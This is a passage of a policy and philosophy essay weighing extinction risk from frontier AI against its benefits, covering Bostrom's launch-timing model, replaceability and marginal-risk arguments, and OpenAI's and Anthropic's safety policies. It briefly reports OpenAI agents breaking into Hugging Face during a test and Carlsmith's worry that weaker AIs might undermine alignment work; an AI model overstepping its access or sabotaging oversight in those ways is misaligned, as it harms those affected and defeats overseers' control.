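Hubinger, at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. If γ is 2 or 3, no amount of wealth would justify a 10% risk, but longer lives could. So for anyone who takes his figure seriously, the argument from benefits depends mainly on medicine. Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without the dangerous AI, which overstates the AI's benefits. Ordinary research will cure some diseases, and narrower AI systems may help to cure others, so only cures beyond these can count in favour of taking the risk.

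The answer also varies from person to person. If γ is 2, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8%. This is because richer people have more to lose in a catastrophe and benefit less from growth. By this logic, the people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, unless they expect their own wealth to grow much faster than everyone else's.

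Jones notes that his model leaves out the options of spending money to make AI safer, which he took up in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), and of waiting until AI is less dangerous. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and that the limits might then be lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

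### Now, later or never

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom was mainly concerned with humanity's survival. He argued that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so we will have to face its risks anyway. If it came first, it could protect us from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If the nanotechnology came first, we would have to survive the risks of both. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

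It is hard to be both very careful and very fast. The argument also works only if waiting wouldn't make superintelligence much safer. More than twenty years later, nobody has built the nanotechnology that was supposed to make waiting dangerous. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste*, another paper from 2003, that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

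Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. This matters a great deal because nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years whatever happens. The calculation includes the years they would lose to extinction, but not the loss of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

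He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. Launching then gives them more years on average if the chance of killing everyone, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

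This calculation treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and his later models allow for this. But the main problem with the 97% figure is that it compares going ahead with never going ahead. The developer could also wait until going ahead might be safer, as a patient might postpone a dangerous operation.

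Suppose that a successful AI would end death on its first day, and that only the 8 billion people alive today count. If launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it means 800 million expected deaths. If five more years of safety research would cut that chance to 5%, waiting means about 310 million ordinary deaths plus a 5% chance of killing the other 7.7 billion people, or about 695 million expected deaths in total. So it would be better to wait, even though both of these assumptions favor launching now. But if the chance of catastrophe were only 1% now and 0.5% in five years, launching now would mean 80 million expected deaths and waiting nearly 350 million, so anyone who thinks the danger is that small has a serious objection to delay.

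Bostrom's timing model extends this comparison to every possible launch date. People have a yearly chance m₀ of dying before the launch and a much lower chance m₁ afterwards, while research reduces the danger of launching at a steady rate r. It's worth waiting as long as another year of research saves more people than die in that year. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

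(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, launching becomes better than waiting once the risk falls to about 19%. Bostrom's tables therefore give a wait of eight months if the risk starts at 20%, just over nine years if it starts at 50%, and no wait if it starts at 5%.

A 19% chance of killing everyone seems far too high to accept, and the figure results partly from a simplification. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. This implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the yearly total implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. The real death rate is about 0.8%, because most people are not yet old. With that rate, under the formula, it is best to launch when the danger has fallen to about 6%. If the danger starts at 20%, reaching that level takes about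 11 years instead of eight months, or slightly less than 11 years if we account for people aging during the wait.

Counting future generations makes the best delay longer. Bostrom describes a model from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) that weighs the danger of superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Roughly, waiting makes sense while each year of research removes more risk than that year's other dangers add. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, then with the same starting danger of 20% and the same rate of research, the best time to launch would be in about 29 years, when the chance of catastrophe had fallen below 1%. Binder was still surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and found that selfish people should accept even more.

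The best launch date also differs from person to person. A year's delay makes almost no difference to a healthy woman of 20, whose death rate is already as low as Bostrom hopes AI will make everyone's, but a dying man may not live long enough for AI to help him. Bostrom argues that if we give priority to those who are worse off, we should launch sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and many can't wait. That may be so, but a total of expected life-years leaves out the young woman's complaint that others are risking her life to save theirs.

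Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study, so he suggests reaching that stage quickly and then pausing, perhaps for some months or a few years, before using the system widely. But a system can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a superintelligence would be much harder to contain.

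Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still considers the paper a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers, or governments might never lift the ban. These are real drawbacks of waiting, but many depend on what other people would do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to work for Anthropic, thinks the benefits alone do not justify the present risk.

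### The taxi driver and the Faust parameter

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back when deciding whether to release GPT-5 in 2025.

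Häggström admits that the cases differ. The taxi passengers know the probability, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for an AI model. A new model can also do far more good than saving five minutes, although eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. And the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. Humanity survived the release of GPT-5, but that doesn't prove the decision to release it was right, just as landing safely on the far side of the bridge wouldn't show that the driver should have attempted the jump.

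No one can make the risk zero. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, since crossing the street is far more dangerous. So there must be a limit somewhere between that and 1%, and regulators in other dangerous fields do set numerical limits. Scott Aaronson, who hopes that AI will save humanity from other threats, calls the largest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%.

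Aaronson is also known for estimating a 2% chance that AI will destroy everyone. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says he took the geometric mean of the roughly 50% that his most worried friends consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends do, so that both groups would sneer at him equally. This figure is a half-joking estimate of the danger, unlike the first 2%, which is a limit on the danger he would accept.

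Häggström puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages, which he thinks is far above any acceptable level, though he doesn't give his own limit. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each model separately, because the risks add up. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 50% at the 35th release. Keeping the total risk to 2% over 35 releases would require a risk of only about 1 in 1,700 for each.

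The releases may not be independent. If the danger depends mostly on a single unknown, such as whether today's methods can control a system much smarter than people, one success might show that later releases are fairly safe too, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. But each new model is more capable than the last, so surviving the weaker ones may be little evidence about the stronger ones. A developer that accepts a risk for one release needs to say how much it will accept for all its releases combined.

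### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a model has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes the number very seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions.

Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in the future. If we count them, a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. His estimates for a future in which people settle other star systems are so large that even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance would mean trillions of expected deaths. By this reasoning, nobody should cross the street, because doing so has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global disaster.

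The same arithmetic can recommend reckless gambles for enormous gains. Suppose someone offers to swap your certainty of one happy year for a 99.9% chance of ten happy years. You accept, and they offer to multiply the years by ten again if you give up another thousandth of your chance. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 10,000 of them you have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly get nothing. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of avoiding this result has a drawback. We must either sometimes turn down a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

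Jones's results contain the same dilemma. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 2 or more, the ceiling on wellbeing rules out such gambles, but then even infinite wealth isn't worth an 8% risk of extinction.

These puzzles are a good reason to distrust an argument against AI that depends on a one in a million chance of extinction, but not to ignore a chance of 2% or 10%, since surgeons and insurers deal with probabilities of that size every day. The case against taking a 10% risk also doesn't depend on the interests of future generations. Häggström thinks longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future, has a lot going for it, but he calls it an impractical detour when AI may kill the people we love by 2030.

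### Would utilitarians accept extinction?

An expected value also depends on whose welfare is counted. Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) that some people at AI companies count the happiness of future AIs, and that this could lead them to accept human extinction.

Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. If AIs became conscious, and could be much happier than people while using fewer resources, the best outcome by this standard might be a universe full of AIs with no humans in it. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss such "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of all resources and leaves humans the rest. He asks what utilitarian staff would do if the public voted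 to keep humans in control of society. They might think human control would mean too much lost happiness, and release AIs that could overrule the vote.

His evidence about what the staff believe is much thinner than his account of the theory. He gives these reasons for thinking that utilitarians have great influence at the companies:

- Several senior people at Anthropic have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Most of the ties he describes are personal, including marriages and a house that Dario Amodei shared with one of the movement's leaders in 2016.
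- He says that effective altruists lead the work on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind too, and have preferred to hire other utilitarians, but he offers no figures.
- Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs will be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs will be fitter to survive.

People aren't utilitarians just because of whom they live with, and many effective altruists work on AI because they want to prevent extinction. Critch's figures for the whole profession are his own estimates, and Hendrycks cites no survey of staff at any company. The one employee he mentions who publicly favoured AIs replacing humans worked at xAI, wasn't a utilitarian in Hendrycks's account, and soon left the company. Hendrycks also concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction,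 though he thinks some might still risk it.

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a contributor to an effective altruism forum called the essay excellent and said that effective altruists must be ready to answer it. A utilitarian can reply that extinction is usually the worst outcome by her standard, because it prevents all the happiness that future people would have had. In the example above, counting future generations raised the best delay from about 11 years to 29. She can add that nobody knows whether AIs will ever feel anything. If they don't, a universe full of them would contain no happiness, so it would be foolish to give up the only beings we know to be capable of it. And even if AIs do become conscious, keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of the universe's resources.

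This is a good answer for the foreseeable future, but it depends on facts that could change. Hendrycks is right that if scientists became confident that AIs were conscious and far happier than people, and if human survival did stand in their way, total utilitarianism would favour the AIs. But many utilitarians would say they aren't certain enough of their theory to act on it in such a case, or that going against a democratic decision would do more harm than good in the long run.

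A developer that appeals to expected benefits ought to say whose benefits it is counting, whatever its staff believe. OpenAI, in its mission, and Anthropic, in its charter, both promise to benefit humanity. If part of the expected gain is the happiness of machines, the developer can't use that part to tell outsiders that the risk is worth taking for their own sake.

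## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher at Anthropic who thinks the benefits of advanced AI don't justify the present risk, sees one remaining reason for a developer to build it, which is that someone else may build it otherwise. Altman reasoned this way in 2015, and it is the first step of the mission argument. Effective altruists call it the replaceability argument. You measure the good or harm an act does by comparing the world in which you do it with the world in which you don't. If someone else would do the same thing in your place, the two worlds may hardly differ.

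### George and the weapons laboratory

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish version, Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover grants that he is right. Pomona College's teaching notes on the paper, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), ask why we find such decisions difficult, and why we often think it immoral to do something we think makes no difference.

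Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal. So by refusing, George would keep his family poor and probably speed up the weapons research.

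Leaving side effects aside, a utilitarian must tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he objected even more strongly to the idea that it was obviously right. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. In his view, George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and he can't be expected to drop it whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences. But Williams thought consequences could sometimes decide the matter. In another of his examples, a captain will have twenty villagers shot unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them himself. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

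Like George, Anthropic fears the technology and expects rivals to be less careful. But George would help the world by working without enthusiasm, and a developer that worked that way wouldn't stay at the frontier. Amodei writes in his November essay that a careful company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### Adding no harm, reducing harm and having an excuse

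People who say "someone else would do it" may be making any of three claims, which need different support.

| Claim | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| I add no harm | A rival would do the same thing just as soon and no more safely | Abstaining would protect nobody |
| I reduce harm | A rival would do it worse, and my taking part doesn't make rivals more dangerous | Outsiders are safer |
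| I am excused | The pressure on me was too great to resist | I did wrong but deserve less blame |

Glover uses an example to answer people who say their contribution to a harm is too small to count. A hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, each bandit taking one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every lunch. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has noticeably reduced anyone's meal. Glover concludes that each bandit has caused his fraction of the total harm, a rule he calls the principle of divisibility. The principle counters a developer's claim that it is only one of many, but not the claim that a rival would have done the same harm in its place.

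Glover also discusses spirals, in which one person's act encourages others to do the same. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) gives the example of voters who stay home because their party always loses, which leads more of its supporters to give up. Something similar happens in frontier AI, where each new company gives the next one another rival to worry about. The notes also discuss fairness. If you stop helping to push a car, the others have to push harder, but Glover thinks that someone who doesn't vote imposes no such burden. A critic can answer that failing to do your part is unfair even when it adds no burden to others.

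Replacement is also less common than people suppose. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, notes that many firms have no fixed number of posts. The trading firm Jane Street hires as many qualified people as it can find, so someone who joins takes nobody's place. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, once made replaceability one of its main ideas. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, withdrew much of that emphasis, because employers often leave a skilled job empty when the best candidate turns it down. Replacement may be incomplete for AI companies too. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its researchers and money would have gone to OpenAI or Google, but probably not all of them. Anthropic added the rest to the race, and the argument that someone else would build it anyway doesn't justify that addition.

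A developer that claims an excuse admits that it did wrong. It might say that competition left it no real choice, and a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint deserves little blame. But English courts refuse the defence of duress to someone who voluntarily joined a violent gang and was then threatened by it. The founders of the frontier companies knew about the race when they joined it, and several joined because of it, so their excuse is weaker than it would be if they had been in the business before the race began.

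The mission argument depends on the claim that the developer reduces harm. If the developer only avoided adding any harm, outsiders would have no reason to want it at the frontier.

### Carlsmith's last resort

Carlsmith gave his view in November 2025, shortly before he started work at Anthropic on the design of Claude's character. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem. People would find it increasingly hard to check those AIs' work, and the AIs might even be trying to undermine that work.

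He thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if developers waited at least a few years and learned more about safety. So he sees no viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now except that others may build it anyway. He warns that people can misuse this justification, for instance when they really just want to be involved. He says it would no longer hold under an enforced agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. He thinks Anthropic should be ready to support such an agreement, and that a time may come when it should drop out of the race on its own.

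Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Only the first concerns rivals. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, his argument depends mainly on the benefits and his confidence in safety, and less on rivals than it seems to. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, so he doesn't think the existence of a worse rival justifies taking any risk, however large.

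One objection to Carlsmith is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither competed.

| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You stop** | Both are safe | The rival wins, and you have no influence |
| **You race** | You win | Both race, and everyone is in danger |

If you were playing against an exact copy of yourself, you would have good reason to hold back, because your copy would do the same. Some decision theorists extend this to people who merely reason as you do. On their view, Anthropic should stop development, because that is the policy it wants every developer to follow.

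Carlsmith replies that the beliefs and aims of some current and potential developers suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choice doesn't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't get them to hold back by holding back itself. This is a good answer about those developers, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic from holding back alongside companies that do reason as it does. And if one determined competitor is years behind, the others have plenty of time before it catches up.

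The table may also misstate what the companies want. If winning the race means a large chance of dying with everybody else, each side should prefer that both stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts that the other will stay at his post. Cooperating doesn't require anyone to act against their own interests, but it does require them to be able to trust one another. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company partly because he regards them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

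The heads of the other main companies now say they would prefer to slow down. Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September proposal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". But Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Some of the coordination Amodei has in mind would also be legally difficult without government support. So by late 2026 the governments looked like a bigger obstacle than the companies, if the companies meant what they said.

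### Krueger's attack on marginal risk

David Krueger, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks the concept of marginal risk, which counts only what one developer adds to the total, lets companies excuse behaviour that people wouldn't tolerate in other fields. He imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous and is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless, their own work would still be unacceptable.

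Most people will agree with him about the laboratory, but the marginal risk there is large. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two together have about a 21% chance. The second laboratory adds 10 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone. Judging by marginal risk is lenient only when others have already made a disaster very likely.

A reader of Krueger's essay gave an example in which each developer has an independent 80% chance of reaching a capability that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough by then. The first to get there decides the outcome for everyone, because an aligned system would prevent the others from doing harm. With n developers, the chance that at least one reaches the lethal capability is 1 − 0.2ⁿ. Multiplying that by 0.9, the chance that the first system isn't aligned, gives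 the chance of catastrophe.

| Developers | Chance that someone reaches the capability | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The risk would fall by 2.88 points if any one of the three developers left, so each can say that it adds less than 3 points. Those three figures add up to only 8.64 points, which leaves about 80 points that nobody answers for. If the three shared the whole risk equally, each would answer for nearly 30 points. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes no difference. On his view, the small figure by itself doesn't excuse any of the three.

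Krueger also raises two practical objections. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even dividing the total risk among them would leave each with a share far too large to accept. Risks also add up across companies as well as across releases. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percentage point in a month, the total rises by 10 points, even though each company can say itّ added very little.

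Another reader objected that hardly anyone defends building dangerous AI by saying it adds only a little risk. People at these companies think they make a good future more likely, so they see their marginal risk as negative. Krueger answered that he was attacking the use of marginal risk in policy, not particular people's motives. Still, the reader describes the mission argument correctly, and the example can be adapted to test it.

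Suppose the third developer is careful and has a 30% chance of aligning its system, while its two rivals each still have a 10% chance. It will be first about a third of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 86.4% without it to 82.7% with it. But its entry lowers the risk only if its own chance of success is above about 19%, nearly twice that of each rival.

That calculation assumes that the careful developer doesn't change how its rivals behave. If the extra competition made them hurry and cut their chance of aligning a system from 10% to 5%, the total would rise again to 86.0% and almost all of the benefit would disappear. At 4%, the careful developer would make things worse. None of these figures comes from evidence, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in, but the answer changes with fairly small differences in how rivals respond.

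The example also treats the developers' chances as independent, although they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people. If the 80% reflects uncertainty about whether the shared technology can become lethal, then either every developer builds lethal technology or none does. The chance of catastrophe is then 72% whether there are one, two or three developers, so a newcomer adds no risk. But if success at alignment is also shared, so that today's methods work either for everybody or for nobody, it makes no difference who is first, and the careful developer can't claim to reduce the risk. Stressing how similar all the companies' systems are therefore helps a developer argue that it adds no harm, but weakens its claim to do any good.

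The reader who devised the example noted that it leaves out the chance of an agreement, and that someone is more likely to defect when there are more parties. A joint halt might cut the risk to 10% but need every company to accept it. If each independently has a 50% chance of accepting, two companies would agree a quarter of the time and three an eighth of the time. The overall chance of catastrophe would then be about 67% with two companies and 79% with three, so the third would add 12 points instead of 2.88. But a company that persuaded its competitors to agree, or gave them a reliable way to check on one another, might do more good through the agreement than harm through its own models.

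### How the companies write rivals into their rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company tracks AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, it added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

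The third condition is a test of marginal risk, which OpenAI would apply itself. The fourth prevents the company from lowering its safeguards to a rival's level, but allows them to be only slightly stronger. So if every other developer had the same clause, the least careful company would largely determine how careful the rest had to be.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decision came after its Astra model approached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that new monitoring was using about 20% extra computing power. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning,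 in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for a rival to do the same.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outran its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says a new version dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the change to TIME by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing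 ahead".

In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

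It does commit itself in certain cases that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed, until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
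- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The mission argument is about a case between the first two, in which a careless rival is close behind. In this case, Anthropic does not promise to delay, but says it would strongly consider it. To defend going ahead on the grounds that others pose similar risks, it must meet extra requirements. It must say so if its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

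These rules answer some of Krueger's criticism, since they prevent Anthropic from publishing only the small number. But Anthropic defines the argument as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid those risks by acting alone, but the leading companies and their governments could avoid them by acting together.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable. He still prefers this to keeping a promise on paper and quietly breaking it. The new policy probably describes more accurately what Anthropic would have done anyway. But the change hurts everyone who might have relied on the old policy, including rivals who would have been more willing to stop if they knew that Anthropic was bound to.

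Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said that if he ran an AI company, he personally would stop if he had concrete signs that a model capable of unlimited harm was malign. If he merely couldn't rule it out, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. A pause might shock governments and other companies into acting, or they might laugh at the company and carry on. He regards this as a political judgement that no test of a model can settle in advance.

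Anthropic announced a small pause of its own on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. Both say the delay could be extended in January if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

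Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market ruins any company that slows down alone, though six weeks is a short time and investors may have expected no lasting loss. The pause differs from the old commitment because Anthropic chose it and can end it at any time.

### Is the race a reason to race?

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If laws come that slowly and AI improves very fast, a developer can't just wait for governments to restrain all developers. By September, Amodei wanted companies to set standards together until laws arrive.

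Amodei says he did not want a slowdown earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or autonomous attacks. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for such research, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable point about research, and it implies that somebody had to build today's models before a pause was worth having. But a company that was behind in 2023 and leads in 2026 will find this argument easy to believe. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can make money from.

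The developers' forecast is also partly self-fulfilling. Each company says that its rivals will go ahead, and those rivals say the same about it. A single developer may be right about the others, but when all the leading developers make this prediction, they are partly predicting their own behaviour, which they control more than anything else in the argument.

Bengio (2026), in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, rejects the race argument for both countries and companies. Americans say that China must not be first to build AI that improves itself, and each American company says it must beat the others because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio thinks that none of these countries or companies is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, winning the race does no good. In the example with three developers, a company that is no better at alignment than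 its rivals only adds to the risk by joining.

This is a strong reply to a developer whose main fear is losing control of AI. It is weaker when the fear is what a hostile government would do with AI it could control, because then it matters a great deal who is first. Developers tend to cite both dangers. But a company that hurries to beat a dictatorship makes a loss of control more likely, so it needs to say how it weighs the two. Amodei's answer includes restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would give American companies more room to slow down.

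Bengio also recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American offer to put atomic weapons under international control. It failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Its failure shows that the obstacle is real, but also that it can do serious harm when each side assumes the other's refusal is final.

### The unilateralist's curse

In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises even when everybody means well. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that several developers could release something like it. Each judges independently, with a 15% chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial. The chance of a mistaken release is then 56% with five developers and 80% with ten, because the most optimistic developer can go ahead however many others hold back.

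The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth, so a sensible bidder bids less than her own estimate. Similarly, a developer that is more confident than its peers that a step is safe should take their hesitation as evidence that it has made a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to what the group would decide.

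The founders of a careful AI company are especially exposed to the curse. Among people who worry about AI, those who start a frontier company believe most strongly that they can build it safely and influence everyone else. Most of the people who thought this was a bad idea did something else, so they take no part in the company's decisions.

A developer can answer that the unilateralist's curse no longer applies once a less careful rival has taken a dangerous step, because holding back no longer prevents that step. The curse is therefore a much stronger objection to whoever goes first, for example by letting AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, than to a company that follows. A developer that wants both to lead and to justify itself by what others would do anyway can't use this answer for the steps it takes first.

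### What would show that a careful developer helps?

The best evidence would be that rivals took costly precautions because of the careful developer's example. Amodei offers some evidence of this. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The companies could confirm this, but so far the account comes from him. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, though Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. OpenAI's tighter rules of August 2026 are poor evidence of Anthropic's influence because they came after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

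The answer also depends on how much the careful developer speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic draws others into that race as well as into competing on safety, and that it could compete on safety from second place. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI. Outsiders mostly see only release dates, but internal records could show whether rivals brought forward training runs or cut tests short when Anthropic released a model. Evaluators working inside several companies would be well placed to check.

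Carlsmith feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it, but he adds that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. Some might have strengthened safety work at other companies, advised governments or done research at an independent laboratory. One such laboratory, Bengio's non-profit LawZero, is trying to build safe AI outside the race and received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany in 2026. A developer will find it harder to argue that it must build frontier models to be useful if these laboratories produce safety methods that the frontier companies adopt, and easier if their methods repeatedly fail on the most capable systems.

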